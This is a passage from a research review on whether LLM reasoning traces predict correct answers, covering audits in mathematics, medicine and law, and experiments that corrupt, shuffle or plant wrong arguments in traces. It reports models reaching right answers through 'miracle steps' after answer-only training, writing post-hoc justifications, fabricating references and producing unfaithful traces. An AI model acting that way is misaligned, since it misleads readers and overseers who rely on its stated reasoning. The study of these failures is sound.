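In both audits, nearly every wrong answer had an identifiable error behind it, but the error was not always easy to see. *Reasoning Jury* discusses an olympiad solution that needed to show that a sequence settles to a constant. The solution used the triangle inequality, a standard tool for such bounds, to claim that every root of the equation *r*^*k* + *r*^(*k*−1) + … + *r* = *k*, other than 1, has absolute value less than 1. But the argument rules out other roots of absolute value exactly 1, not larger ones. For *k* = 2, the equation is *r*² + *r* = 2, which has the root −2. A reader who knows the usual argument will be inclined to accept this step without checking it, and the rest of the solution depends on it.

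The first error in a trace is also not always the one that makes the answer wrong. Yeadon and colleagues gave their annotators an invented example in which a body falls from a height *R*, but step 2 of the solution gives it as 2*R* and the later steps use that height. Step 7 contains a separate mistake about a displacement, which determines the numerical answer, so correcting step 2 would leave the answer wrong. Such cases are one reason agreement on the exact step was so low, and a reader who has found one error in a trace shouldn't assume it explains the answer.

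One of the most common fatal defects in Nemotron's long traces was extended reasoning from a false premise that the model never corrected. A reader who checks each step only against the previous one can easily miss this defect.

Counting tasks are an extreme case, in which no line of the working can show whether the answer is right. In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) gave 205 models a string of identical items separated by a delimiter and asked how many there were. The models counted almost perfectly up to some length and then failed abruptly. The median limit was 50 items and the highest was 627. In 77 models that could run with reasoning on or off, reasoning used a median of 224 times as many tokens, and the median gain was zero.

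Dai and Fan argue that a trace helps when the model can write down a running value and find its place again. Three of the models, for example, could follow chains of pointers well beyond the lengths at which they lost count. But when all the items look the same, nothing ties the note "50 so far" to a particular item in the string. A trace can then read 48, 49, 50 with no arithmetic error even if the model has skipped an item, so the reader has to count the string to check the answer.

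The wrong counts also followed a pattern. Gemini 3.7 Flash was exactly 100 short in 32 of its 47 errors beyond its limit. It made the same mistake when it had to give the answer in words or with the digits spaced apart, so the mistake did not come from writing the final number. The model may have dropped the hundred somewhere in its reasoning text, which Dai and Fan's test cannot rule out.

### How bad mathematics reaches a correct answer

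Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed catalogue of the opposite case, where a correct answer follows bad working, in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*. They trained a small Qwen model with a reward based only on the final answer. Four annotators with a strong background in mathematics then read its solutions to problems from four competition benchmarks and sorted the flaws behind correct answers into six types.

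| Type | Count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | 34 | Divides by *x* without ruling out *x* = 0. The solution is *x* = 2, so no harm results. |
| Numerical coincidence | 22 | "Cancels" the two sixes in 16/64 and gets 1/4. |
| Inductive overgeneralization | 21 | Tests *n* = 1, 2 and 3 and declares the pattern true for every *n*. |
| Miracle steps | 21 | Solves a wrong equation, gets *x* = −827, and writes *x* = 73 on the next line. |
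| Unverified assumptions | 18 | Assumes that the triangle is equilateral. The triangle of largest area, which the problem asks about, is. |
| Outcome irrelevance | 15 | Finds *x* = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value. |

Unlike the other flaws, miracle steps involve working that doesn't lead to the answer even by luck, which suggests the model may already have had the answer. To test this, Mang and colleagues made the model answer without any reasoning and listed its 64 most likely answers to each problem. The list included the correct answer for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of those with other flaws. For an AIME problem, 64 random guesses would include the correct answer about 6% of the time.

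Mang and colleagues think the model probably memorized some of the answers from its training text, since the problems were too hard for it to solve at a glance and the answers too varied to guess. The inference is reasonable, but they acknowledge that the link is only a correlation. A model that can use a problem's wording to narrow the answer to a few dozen candidates would also do well on this test.

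Human annotators found flaws in the working of 152 of this model's 403 correct answers, or 38%. That is more than twice the 16% in the physics corpus, and much of the difference comes from how each audit defines a flaw. The physics rules do not count a missing proof as an error, but three of the six types in the table (neglected preconditions, overgeneralization and unverified assumptions) are mostly gaps of that kind, and they account for 73 of the 131 flaws. If none of those 73 counted under the physics rules, the rate would be somewhere near 17%. The close match with physics may be a coincidence, because the models and questions are so different.

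The right standard depends on what the reader wants from the trace. A competition that asks only for a number gives contestants no reason to prove that there are no other solutions, and a solution that skips this proof may still be good evidence that the number is correct. A reader who wants to use the argument as a proof needs the stricter standard.

Larger models make the same mistakes. Mang and colleagues picked 32 questions on which the small model had sometimes reached the correct answer, but never through sound reasoning, and gave them to four leading models of 2025. Annotators found flaws in the reasoning behind 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude Sonnet 4's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. On a geometry question that placed four points on one line, all four models overlooked that the points could be in different orders.

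These rates are weak evidence of how often the models go wrong in general, because the questions were chosen for having a shortcut to the answer. The o4-mini figure is particularly doubtful because that model wrote very brief solutions, and the annotators sometimes couldn't tell whether a step was wrong or just missing.

### More attempts, more lucky answers

Flawed traces that reach correct answers matter more when a model gets many attempts at a problem. Pass@N, a common measure of what a model can do, is the share of problems for which at least one of N attempts gives the correct answer. A model that guessed AIME answers blindly would be right once in a thousand attempts on average, so with 1,024 attempts per problem, pass@N would count about 64% of the problems as solved.

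Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, studied correct answers reached through flawed reasoning in Llama models and in Qwen models specialized for mathematics. None were reasoning models, though all wrote out their working. Human annotators read the solutions with correct answers and rejected those with unexplained jumps, invalid logic, miscalculations or misread concepts, but could ignore small errors that didn't affect the answer. In one rejected solution, the model calculated the sum of 1 and the cube roots of 2 and 4 as about 3.32, when it is about 3.85. In another, the model assumed three values of the function it was supposed to find.

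More attempts raised accuracy by both the answer key and the annotators' standard, but the gap between the two remained, including when a second model scored each step and steered the search towards promising ones. The share of flawed solutions among correct answers rose with the difficulty of the benchmark, as it had for Minerva. It was also higher for the general Llama models than for the mathematical Qwen models. Even a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters had a lower share than a Llama model with 70 billion, which was more prone to jump to an answer and to make logical errors.

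Wang and colleagues also compared pass@N with the more practical method of letting a scoring model choose one of the N solutions. Pass@N was far ahead when solutions were graded by the answer key, which suggests that a better scoring model could find many more good solutions. The lead was much smaller by the annotators' standard. For many of the extra problems that pass@N got right by the answer key, none of the N solutions was good, so no scoring model could have chosen a good one.

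Audits of traces bear on a dispute about what training with an answer-only reward achieves. In 2025 Yue and colleagues reported that, with enough attempts, a base model without this training solves at least as many problems as the trained version. They concluded that the training mostly makes a model quicker to find solutions it could already reach. Wen and colleagues objected that pass@N counts the base model's lucky answers as successes. They proposed CoT-Pass@K, which counts a problem as solved only if at least one of K attempts has both a correct answer and correct reasoning. They found that the trained model stays ahead of the base model by that measure.

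Wang and colleagues' results make the objection plausible, but CoT-Pass@K has a similar weakness. Nobody can read a thousand traces per problem, so a language model has to judge them, and with enough attempts it will pass a flawed trace, just as some attempts will reach the right answer by luck. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Mang and colleagues used as a judge, passed 9 of 304 solutions that people had rejected, or 3%. That error rate is low for single traces, but if a thousand attempts at a problem include 20 flawed traces with correct answers, a judge with the same error rate has about a 45% chance of passing at least one and so counting the problem as soundly solved.

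### Rewarding the working

A reward based only on the final answer can tolerate bad working, so the natural remedy is to reward the working itself. Models that score each step already exist, but the one Mang and colleagues tried was poor at spotting solutions that reach the correct answer through flawed working. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flaws it caught with the share of its flags that were correct, was 0.38 out of 1.

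Mang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a ten-point rubric for each training problem. The rubrics give points for steps such as stating a domain restriction or linking one step to the next, and are meant to suit any valid method. They then trained a small model to mark solutions by these rubrics, and it reached an F1 score of 0.69. When training the model that solves the problems, they replaced the answer-only reward with this mark out of ten. They compared the resulting model with the one trained on answers alone on the 30 problems of AIME 2024.

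| Problems solved within 1,024 attempts | Answer-only reward | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| By the answer key | 58% | 84% |
| By the answer key and Gemini's check of the working | 27% | 63% |

The improvement is large by either standard. Gemini accepted at least one solution for fewer than half of the problems counted as solved with the answer-only reward, and for three quarters with rubrics. Gemini was too strict, since people overturned 93 of its 388 objections (24%) in a sample they checked. But it was about equally strict with both models, so this doesn't explain the difference between them.

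The human labels, however, show a much smaller effect on how often a correct answer has flawed working. Annotators found flaws in 38% of the first model's correct answers and 33% of the rubric-trained model's. The difference is small enough to be chance (the 95% interval runs from about −2 to +11 points, even if each solution counts as independent). The number of correct answers with sound working clearly increased, from 251 to 304, but the total number of correct answers rose too. The rubric-trained model may also have solved harder problems, on which flaws are more common, so the comparison could understate the rubrics' effect. Still, a correct answer from the rubric-trained model gives a reader little more reason to assume the working is sound than one from the first model.

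Rubrics changed the kinds of flaws in the solutions. By Gemini's classification, miracle steps fell from 175 to 50 and neglected preconditions from 232 to 113, while errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118. These counts leave out solutions that Gemini gave full marks under the rubric, so they exclude flaws that this kind of reward can't detect. Of the correct solutions that the small marking model gave ten out of ten, 17.6% were still flawed.

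One problem shows the change. A process reflects a point in the *x*-axis, moves it up by 2 and reflects it in the *y*-axis. After six rounds the point is at (−7, −1), and the question asks where it started. The model trained on answers alone mistook each of the three moves for a whole round, so it undid two rounds instead of six. Any even number of rounds returns a point to where it started, so its answer was correct by luck. The rubric-trained model worked out that two rounds cancel and gave the correct answer for that reason. It then checked the result by going through all six rounds, and once wrote (7, 1) instead of (7, 3). Both solutions count as flawed when annotated under the six types.

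## Audits in medicine, law and other fields where steps are harder to check

A competent reader can check a line of algebra by redoing it, but no calculation can settle whether a patient's symptoms fit one disease better than another, or whether a government had good enough reason to restrict a publication. Even experts are sometimes unsure. In *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026), physicians labelled 305 segments of model-written reasoning about 40 urology cases, marking 52% correct, 24% incorrect and 23% uncertain. The share of flawed segments is 24% or 48%, depending on whether the uncertain ones count as flawed.

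A trace without errors is weaker evidence of a correct answer in these fields than in arithmetic, where valid steps from true premises guarantee the right result. In medicine, such steps only make a diagnosis probable. If a patient's findings point to pneumonia with a probability of 80%, a doctor who reasons perfectly will diagnose pneumonia and be wrong about one such patient in five. A trace in these fields can be sound only in the sense that it draws a reasonable conclusion from the evidence, so we should expect some sound traces to end in wrong answers.

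Most auditors compare the model's reasoning with an explanation written by experts. This makes grading easier, but the explanation can reveal the correct answer to graders and influence their scores. A good argument that differs from the experts' may also lose marks.

### Flawed reasoning behind correct diagnoses

The best-known medical result comes from a model that is now outdated. In 2024, Jin and colleagues tested GPT-4 with vision, an early OpenAI model that accepted images, on diagnostic picture quizzes. About a third of its correct answers had flawed rationales, most often because it had misread the image.

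Maharana, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Right Prediction, Wrong Reasoning*, found flawed reasoning behind an even higher share of correct answers, also in models that were not reasoning models. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash had to decide whether patients at an Indian hospital had rheumatoid arthritis, an autoimmune disease of the joints. Specialists rated the models' reasons for ten patients, five with the disease and five without. Each model diagnosed each patient in four set-ups, some of which gave it records of earlier patients, for a total of 80 diagnoses. The models got 71 right, but the specialists fully accepted the reasons for only 24 of the 80, so at least 47 of the 71 correct diagnoses (66%) came with flawed reasons. For Gemini, at least 13 of 34 correct diagnoses (38%) came with a major flaw, which the specialists' scale defines as entirely unsound reasoning.

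These shares all come from the same ten patients and a yes-or-no question that random guessing would get right half the time. It is also unclear how the models came to write their reasons, because the published prompts contain an instruction to state only the diagnosis.

GPT-5 did far better on exam questions. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Singh and Chandrasekhar, 2026) tested it on 203 questions from an American exam for trainee orthopaedic surgeons, and it answered 159 correctly. A reviewer compared its reasoning for 44 of the correct answers with the official explanations and gave full marks to all but 2 (5%, with a 95% interval of about 1% to 15%).

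The newer model probably explains part of this gap, but the answers were also easier to justify. An exam question usually has a standard justification, and a model that remembers the correct option may well remember the reason printed beside it. The prompt also asked for the answer first and "brief reasoning" second, which gave the model few chances to make mistakes in its explanation.

Singh and Chandrasekhar scored reasoning only for correct answers, so their study gives how often a correct answer has flawed reasoning, P(flawed | correct), but not how often sound reasoning comes with a correct answer, P(correct | sound). They acknowledge that knowing correct answers have good reasoning is of little use if you can't tell which answers are correct.

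They did check GPT-5's references for both correct and wrong answers. It had fabricated or misrepresented the source in 7 of the 44 correct answers and 22 of the 44 wrong ones. Wrong answers made up half of this sample but 22% of the whole exam, so the counts need reweighting to show how well references predict correctness. On the whole exam, an answer would be correct about 86% of the time when its reference was sound and 53% of the time when it wasn't. Checking the reference therefore helps predict whether an answer is correct, although an answer with a bad reference is still slightly more likely to be right than wrong. Reweighting also lowers the overall share of bad references from the published one in three to about 23%.

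### When reasoning and diagnosis receive similar scores

The strongest evidence for a close link between the quality of reasoning and the accuracy of the answer comes from a hospital in Johannesburg. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026) had panels of two specialists write a diagnosis and their reasoning for 300 real cases. Ten models worked on the same records, and a jury of three language models scored their diagnoses and reasoning separately against the panels'. The two scores had a rank correlation of 0.85, where 1 would mean that they put the responses in the same order.

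Much of this correlation could come from the scoring method. The jury had the correct diagnosis in front of it, and an argument for a wrong diagnosis, however sensible, will usually differ from the panel's argument for the right one. Mistakes by the panel would also raise the correlation, because a model that reasoned well to the right diagnosis would lose marks on both scores. Bassett and colleagues had senior specialists reconsider 20 cases in which the panels and the models disagreed most, and the results favoured the models' combined diagnosis. The study therefore shows that a model which departs from the experts' diagnosis also tends to depart from their reasoning, but not how often a reader without the experts' diagnosis could spot the departure.

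### Guessing and defensible alternatives

Multiple-choice questions weaken the link between trace and answer because a model with no good argument can still pick the right option. Sometimes the trace shows the model guessing, as when a Llama model had to say, in Korean, what fraction of the world's population lived in poorer countries in 1997. It reasoned that the share was probably over 40%, noted that it lacked the data, and suggested a value near the middle of the options, "such as 40% or 55%".

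Removing the answer options from multiple-choice questions helps show how much guessing matters. *The Performance of DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3 in Complex Medical Scenarios* reports that Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 90.7% to 88.9% without options, and DeepSeek R1's from 86.4% to 80.9%. Neither drop was statistically significant. If each question had five options and the models guessed blindly whenever they didn't know the answer, they would score about 91% and 85% with options, close to their actual scores. If guessing explains the full drops, it accounts for about 2% of Gemini's correct answers and 6% of R1's. The share could be much larger for a yes-or-no question, such as the one about arthritis, or for a weaker model.

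In the same paper, most of Gemini's errors, particularly on the questions without options, were clinically reasonable answers that differed from the key. A physician might find nothing wrong with the traces behind these answers. Wrong answers with good reasoning may therefore be much more common in medicine than in mathematics or physics.

Several good arguments may also lead to the same diagnosis. *Clinical Reasoning Graphs* (2026) describes a way to convert diagnostic traces into networks of findings, diagnoses and the links between them. Two models' networks were about as similar when both models got a case right (0.488) as when both got it wrong (0.484). If each diagnosis had only one good argument, the networks should have been more similar when both models were right. The result fits the idea that there are several, though a measure too coarse to detect good reasoning would give the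 same result.

### Traces that do not support their own answers

A trace can also fail to support the answer that follows it, and a grader can test this without knowing the subject. In *Beg to Differ*, Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025) collected about 66,000 responses from six Llama and Qwen models to multiple-choice questions in six languages, mainly on history, politics and general facts. They translated the responses into English, removed the final answers, and had another model infer which option each trace supported. They counted a trace as inconsistent if the inferred option differed from the original model's answer.

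The table shows how well consistency predicts correctness for the version of Qwen3-32B that writes a long trace, calculated from their published rates.

| | English | Korean |
|---|---|---|
| All answers that are correct | 88.1% | 81.1% |
| Correct when the trace supports the answer | 88.4% | 83.0% |
| Correct when it does not | 55% | 60% |
| Wrong answers with a trace that supports them | 97% | 82% |

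When a trace is inconsistent with its answer, the answer is less likely to be correct, by about 33 percentage points in English and 23 in Korean. But inconsistent traces are rare, occurring in 0.9% of English responses and 8.5% of Korean ones. A trace that supports its answer is little evidence that the answer is correct, because nearly every wrong answer has one too. The test also doesn't check whether the trace is true, so a trace that starts from a wrong date and reasons consistently from it will pass.

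Ovalle and colleagues report that inconsistent traces are at least twice as common in languages that don't use the Latin script, but among correct answers, nearly all of this difference comes from Korean. For the thinking version of Qwen, the share of correct answers with inconsistent traces was 6.3% in Korean, 1.3% in Hindi, 1.1% in Ukrainian, 0.9% in Arabic and 0.6% in English. Something specific to Korean, perhaps the translation, is a more likely cause than script. The only translation check they describe covered 30 Spanish examples.

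The judge is another weak point, because it chose the same option as the human annotators on only 62.5% of the 24 items where the annotators agreed with each other. In one published example, a trace rejects option A because Africa does not have the lowest economic growth, and then argues for option D, but the judge inferred A. If many of the inconsistencies are judge errors like this, real ones may be rarer, and a stronger sign of a wrong answer, than the table suggests.

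### Legal arguments and raters who disagree

In law, even qualified judges reach opposite conclusions from the same facts. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 the facts of recent freedom-of-expression cases at the European Court of Human Rights and had it write a legal assessment and predict whether the court found a violation. Three senior law students scored 60 assessments, covering 22 cases, for how fully each one dealt with the steps of the court's reasoning. The students read the written assessments, not the model's hidden trace.

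The average reasoning-quality score was 4.27 out of 5 when the prediction was correct and 4.20 when it was wrong. The correlation between score and correctness was 0.08, which Raina and colleagues take as evidence that reasoning quality essentially does not indicate whether the prediction is correct.

Their data can't support so strong a conclusion. The court found a violation in 77% of the cases, so a program that always predicts a violation would be right 77% of the time. GPT-5.4 matched that figure exactly with two of the three prompts and beat it by one case with the third. If the model writes a thousand words of argument but mostly defaults to "violation", its answer is close to a guess. Whether it is right then depends on whether the case is typical, and the assessment has little effect.

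The students' scores also varied too little to reveal much, since nearly all were 4 or 5. Agreement between the students on how fully a step was covered was only 0.09, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Raina and colleagues point out that such bunching lowers the coefficient even when raters mostly agree, and the students were within one point of each other 87% of the time. But bunching hides a correlation with correctness for the same reason. If we take the 0.09 at face value, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as about 0.24 when the scores of three such raters are averaged. The 95% interval around the observed 0.08 includes 0.24, running from about −0.18 to 0.33 even if all 60 assessments count as independent.

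One case shows why such judgements are difficult. Turkish authorities had withheld printouts and photocopies from a prisoner. A lower court found this unlawful, the Constitutional Court disagreed, and the European court accepted the restriction because staff could not reasonably check large numbers of copies for hidden messages. GPT-5.4 missed this practical point and received 2 out of 5 for that step. Someone who knows the law but hasn't thought about how prisons handle post could easily miss it too.

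Raters in medicine also find reasoning harder to judge than answers. In *Punching Above Its Weight*, which compares DeepSeek-R1 with OpenAI's o1 on questions about pancreatic cancer, agreement between raters, corrected for chance, was 0.81 for the responses and 0.62 for the reasoning. The two models were about equally accurate, but raters gave full marks for reasoning to 75% of R1's responses and 5% of o1's. Only DeepSeek publishes the raw trace, so the raters may have been scoring how much of its model's reasoning each company shows.

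### Recall with a justification added afterwards

A model may recognize a case, recall the answer, and then write an argument for it. The argument can still be good, as GPT-5's exam answers show, but its quality has little to do with how the model got the answer. In a likely example from *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly diagnosed a rare neurological condition that most of the human analysts missed, but its reasoning was incoherent and gave no adequate evidence for the diagnosis.

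An audit can find cases that look like recall, but it can't confirm that recall occurred. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) points out that confirming it would require changing the evidence or the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes.

*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) came closer by testing a model's explanations against measured results. In one task, the model repeatedly adjusted the settings of a compiler, the program that translates source code into processor instructions, to make a piece of code run faster. In the other, it adjusted the training settings of a neural network. Each time, it also explained why the change should help, and the explanation counted as successful if the measurements moved as predicted.

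With the compiler, 72% of the changes helped but only 41% of the explanations held up. For one piece of code, the model claimed that its changes would reduce cache misses, which occur when the processor fetches data from slower memory. The code ran up to 1.3% faster, but the miss rate stayed at about 22.2%. Chacón Sartori suggests that the model relied on rules of thumb from its training text, which often work for reasons that the available measurements don't reveal. If so, the model made up explanations for changes it had recalled.

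With the neural network, 60% of the changes helped and 90% of the explanations were sound. The model had direct evidence of when training became unstable, but not of how to fix it. In one round, it correctly attributed the instability to a recent change of training algorithm and tried a standard remedy, but the network's error on held-out data rose from 0.77 to 1.17.

Chacón Sartori attributes the reversal to how much the model could observe, but acknowledges that the tasks also differed in other ways, such as the number of available settings. A measurement can also move as predicted by coincidence. The four percentages don't show how often changes succeeded when measurements confirmed their explanations, but they limit the possible range if they all cover the same attempts. That success rate could be anywhere from 32% to 100% with the compiler, and from 56% to 67% with the neural network.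 For the neural network, a confirmed explanation could therefore raise the chance of success by at most 7 points over the 60% base rate.

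## Experiments that corrupt or edit the trace

An audit can show that sound traces usually come before correct answers, but the model might have given the same answer after a worse trace, or after none. To find out whether the soundness mattered, an experimenter has to change the trace and see what happens to the answer.

These experiments bear on prediction only indirectly. If a model's answer depends on the steps it has written, a wrong step will tend to spoil the answer, so a reader who finds one has good reason to doubt the result. If the answer doesn't depend on the steps, the quality of the trace may still predict whether the answer is correct, but only because something else, such as an easy question, made both of them good. That prediction can fail when the questions change.

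### Training on wrong traces

Bhambri and colleagues tested whether a model learns to answer better from correct traces than from incorrect ones. They used questions that can be answered in two steps, classifying the question and retrieving the relevant facts. One question was who else employed Morus Hasratyan while he worked for Haigazian University from 1965 to 1966. The first step is to classify the relation between the two periods of employment as "during". The second is to find the line showing that he worked at the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975. For each training question, a program wrote a correct trace of these two steps and an incorrect one with the wrong category and facts. Both traces ended in the correct answer.

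They trained a small Llama model and a small Qwen model on answers alone, on correct traces with answers, and on incorrect traces with answers. The table gives the percentage of test questions each model then answered correctly. CoTemp has questions about overlapping periods, like the one in the example. MARCO uses real search queries, and bAbI is the set of simple reading-comprehension questions discussed earlier.

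| Training data | CoTemp, Qwen | CoTemp, Llama | MARCO, Qwen | MARCO, Llama | bAbI, Qwen | bAbI, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers alone | 60.3 | 44.7 | 3.4 | 33.4 | 97.9 | 96.5 |
| Correct traces | 52.9 | 39.6 | 26.3 | 33.7 | 94.4 | 94.4 |
| Incorrect traces | 63.9 | 45.6 | 20.3 | 28.9 | 95.2 | 86.2 |

Training on incorrect traces gave better results than training on correct ones in three of the six columns and worse results in the other three. The Llama model trained on incorrect traces answered the Hasratyan question correctly, although its trace gave the relation as "overlap" and cited a job at a Royal Air Force college in 1959.

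The first row makes this much less surprising. On CoTemp and bAbI, the models did better with no trace than with correct ones, so these tasks don't need a trace, and there was little benefit for incorrect traces to remove. Correct traces gave a large benefit only to Qwen on MARCO, and incorrect traces preserved most of it. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model, tested only on CoTemp, scored 82.9% without traces, 82.0% with correct ones and 79.3% with incorrect ones.

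The "incorrect" traces were also partly correct. On CoTemp, the models trained on them still retrieved the right facts 57% of the time (Qwen) and 74% of the time (Llama). On MARCO, they retrieved the right facts more often than the models trained on correct traces.

The results so far don't establish what a correct trace implies about the answer. The 28% figure discussed earlier is little help, because Bhambri and colleagues do not tie it to a particular dataset or model. The rates they report for correct traces followed by wrong answers are more useful. They describe these rates as shares of samples, but the rates only fit their other results as shares of the correct traces. On bAbI, for example, the Llama model retrieved the right facts in 24.7% of traces, and 22.6% of all items had both a correct trace and a correct answer. At most about 2% of items could therefore have had a correct trace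 and a wrong answer, but the reported rate is 5.5%.

On that reading, and if the published rates all describe the Llama model trained on correct traces, its answers were correct this often:

| Dataset | Both steps correct | At least one step wrong |
|---|---|---|
| bAbI | 94% | 94% |
| CoTemp | 48% | 36% |
| MARCO | 5% | about 40% |

A correct trace doesn't predict a correct answer on bAbI, and predicts one only weakly on CoTemp. On MARCO, answers are less likely to be correct when the trace is correct, which can hardly be an effect of good reasoning. The most likely explanation is the mix of questions. Some MARCO questions ask for a name or a number and others for a description, and a model's description will rarely match the wording of the reference answer. If the model's steps were correct mostly on the description questions, correct traces would tend to occur with answers marked wrong.

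The earlier test of independence covered only the models trained on incorrect traces. Their training data paired every wrong trace with a correct answer, so training did not reward relying on the trace. A lack of correlation in these models would show only that training can make a model's answers independent of its traces.

### Mazes with checkable traces

*Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025), from the same Arizona State University group, reports a cleaner version of the experiment on a task where a trace does help. The group trained small models from scratch to find a path through a maze on a 30 × 30 grid, using traces logged from A\*, a standard search algorithm. A\* keeps a list of cells to explore, repeatedly expands the most promising one, and stops when it reaches the goal. Because A\*'s rules are exact, a program can replay a model's trace and reject it at the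 first illegal operation, such as a step into a wall.

A model trained on one type of maze found a correct path in 79.9% of new mazes of that type, and 97.7% of those correct paths had valid traces. The share of correct paths with valid traces was lower in other tests, falling to 51.8% in a smaller run on mazes that needed longer searches than any in training. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that trace validity does not reliably predict a correct path, because if it did, every correct path would have a valid trace.

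That argument treats P(sound | correct) and P(correct | sound) as the same. In this experiment, a valid trace perfectly predicts a correct path, but only by definition. A trace counts as valid only if it reaches the goal by legal steps and the model's path is the one the search produced. The definition doesn't settle how often an invalid trace precedes a correct path, but that can be calculated from the published rates.

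| Model and test mazes | Correct paths | Valid traces among correct paths | Correct paths among invalid traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branching mazes without loops | 79.9% | 97.7% | 8% |
| Smaller run, longest searches | 16.2% | 51.8% | 9% |
| Randomly placed walls | 56.2% | 81.1% | 20% |
| Randomly placed walls, after reinforcement learning | 89.1% | 43.4% | 82% |

In the first three rows, an invalid trace strongly predicts a wrong path, even where nearly half of the correct paths have invalid traces. In the last row, Valmeekam and colleagues trained the model further with a reward that depended only on whether the path was correct, which is roughly how developers train reasoning models. Its accuracy rose by about 33 percentage points, but its traces got worse and an invalid trace became a weak predictor of a wrong path. This didn't happen to the model trained on mazes without loops, whose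 traces stayed valid, so answer-only rewards can weaken the link between trace and answer but don't always.

In their main intervention, Valmeekam and colleagues shuffled the traces among the training problems, so that each maze came with the search log of a different maze. The resulting models never wrote a valid trace, but they found a correct path in 83.3% of mazes without loops, compared with 79.9% for the model trained on matching traces and 10.0% for one trained on paths alone. In mazes with randomly placed walls, training on shuffled traces gave 89.1%, compared with 56.2% for matching traces.

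The objection about tasks that need no trace doesn't apply to this result, because the model trained on paths alone did so badly. Something about writing a long, maze-like text helped, other than the information in it. Valmeekam and colleagues suspect that consistency matters more than meaning. Their evidence is that models trained on a mixture of matching and swapped traces did worse than models trained on either kind alone. Alternatively, a model may be able to learn either to use a trace or to ignore it, and a mixture makes both strategies unreliable.

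But the experiment compares different models. It shows that a small model can learn to answer without using the content of its trace when that content is useless and the correct answer always follows. A model trained on matching traces might still use them, and the 8% in the table suggests that the answer goes wrong when the trace does. Testing whether a given model uses its trace requires altering the trace just before that model answers.

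### Cutting, swapping and shuffling before the answer

Researchers began editing traces at answer time before reasoning models existed. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) reports that Lanham and colleagues cut traces short and inserted errors in 2023 and found that models could often still reach the correct answer.

In *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) ran a fuller version of this experiment on five open reasoning models, the largest being gpt-oss-120b. Each model wrote a trace for a multiple-choice question. The researchers then gave part or all of the trace back to the model, ended the reasoning there, and made the model answer immediately with a single letter. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions with four options each, accuracy ranged from 31% to 42% with no trace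 and from 49% to 73% with the full trace. The pattern was similar on MMLU-Pro, a much larger set with up to ten options per question.

They also replaced the trace with other texts of the same length. The ranges below cover all five models and both sets of questions.

| Text given to the model | Change in accuracy compared with no trace, in points |
|---|---|
| Its own full trace | +18 to +33 |
| The same tokens in random order | 0 to +11 |
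| A trace for a different question | −18 to +3 |
| Random tokens | −4 to +4 |

The content of the trace matters a great deal for a model trained in the usual way. A swapped trace ranges from useless to very damaging for these models, though it was harmless in the maze models. One would expect this difference, because the maze models were trained from the start on traces about some other maze, while ordinary reasoning models were trained on traces about the question.

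It is less clear which content matters. The conclusion often appears near the end of a full trace, and the model may copy the letter from there. Accuracy rose fastest in the last 40% of the trace, which fits that explanation, although the model still had to work out the conclusion somewhere. The experiment shows that the answer depends on the trace, but not that it depends on each step or that the steps are valid.

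A trace can also make answers worse. On GPQA Diamond, between 7% and 11% of questions were answered correctly with no trace but incorrectly with the full trace. Confidence rose over the course of the trace whether the answer was correct or wrong.

Ballon and colleagues also passed unfinished traces from one model to another, usually a stronger one, choosing traces that had so far led the first model to a wrong answer. Given the first fifth of such a trace from GPQA Diamond, the second model answered correctly 21% to 34% of the time if it had to answer at once, and 43% to 68% of the time if it could continue reasoning. With four fifths of the trace, these ranges fell to 16–25% and 26–50%. The second model could therefore often recover from early mistakes, but recovered less often from a long stretch of bad reasoning, though the questions that a model still gets wrong after four fifths of its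 trace may also be harder. An error near the start of a long trace is thus weaker evidence against the answer than one the model still relies on near the end.

### Steps that make no difference

Many individual steps seem to have little influence on the answer. A 2025 paper from Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, reported by Quanta Magazine, found that 30% to 60% of the steps in open reasoning models' traces had "minimal causal impact" on answers to mathematics questions. Removing half of the steps barely reduced accuracy.

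These steps may still matter, because deleting a step can change nothing when another step repeats its work. Suppose a model counts the multiples of 4 from 10 to 50 by subtracting multipliers and then lists all ten as a check. Deleting either calculation leaves the answer at 10, even though the model needs at least one of them. A careful reader may also want to see the check.

The finding explains why an error in the trace is an imperfect sign that the answer is wrong. If half of the steps don't affect the answer, and errors are as likely in those steps as in the others, about half of all errors will be harmless. The physics audit described earlier found many harmless errors of this kind. Readers can't tell from the wording which steps affect the answer.

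In calculations, a wrong intermediate result probably predicts a wrong answer better than a badly worded explanation does. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) tested traces that kept their numbers and symbols but not their words, on tasks such as multiplying long numbers. Accuracy hardly changed. The trace in these tasks seems to work like the variables in a computer program, storing values until a later step uses them.

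### Planting a wrong argument

In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) had OpenAI's o3 write a plausible but flawed argument for one wrong answer to each of 7,186 problems in mathematics, code, law and other fields. They placed this argument at the start of a model's trace, as if the model had written it, and let the model continue. They counted only cases where the model had originally taken a different position from the argument.

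Their standard for faithfulness has three parts:

- Without the planted argument, the trace and the answer have to support the same conclusion.
- With it, they have to do so as well, unless the model points out what was wrong when it changes its mind.
- The planted argument has to change the conclusion of either the trace or the answer.

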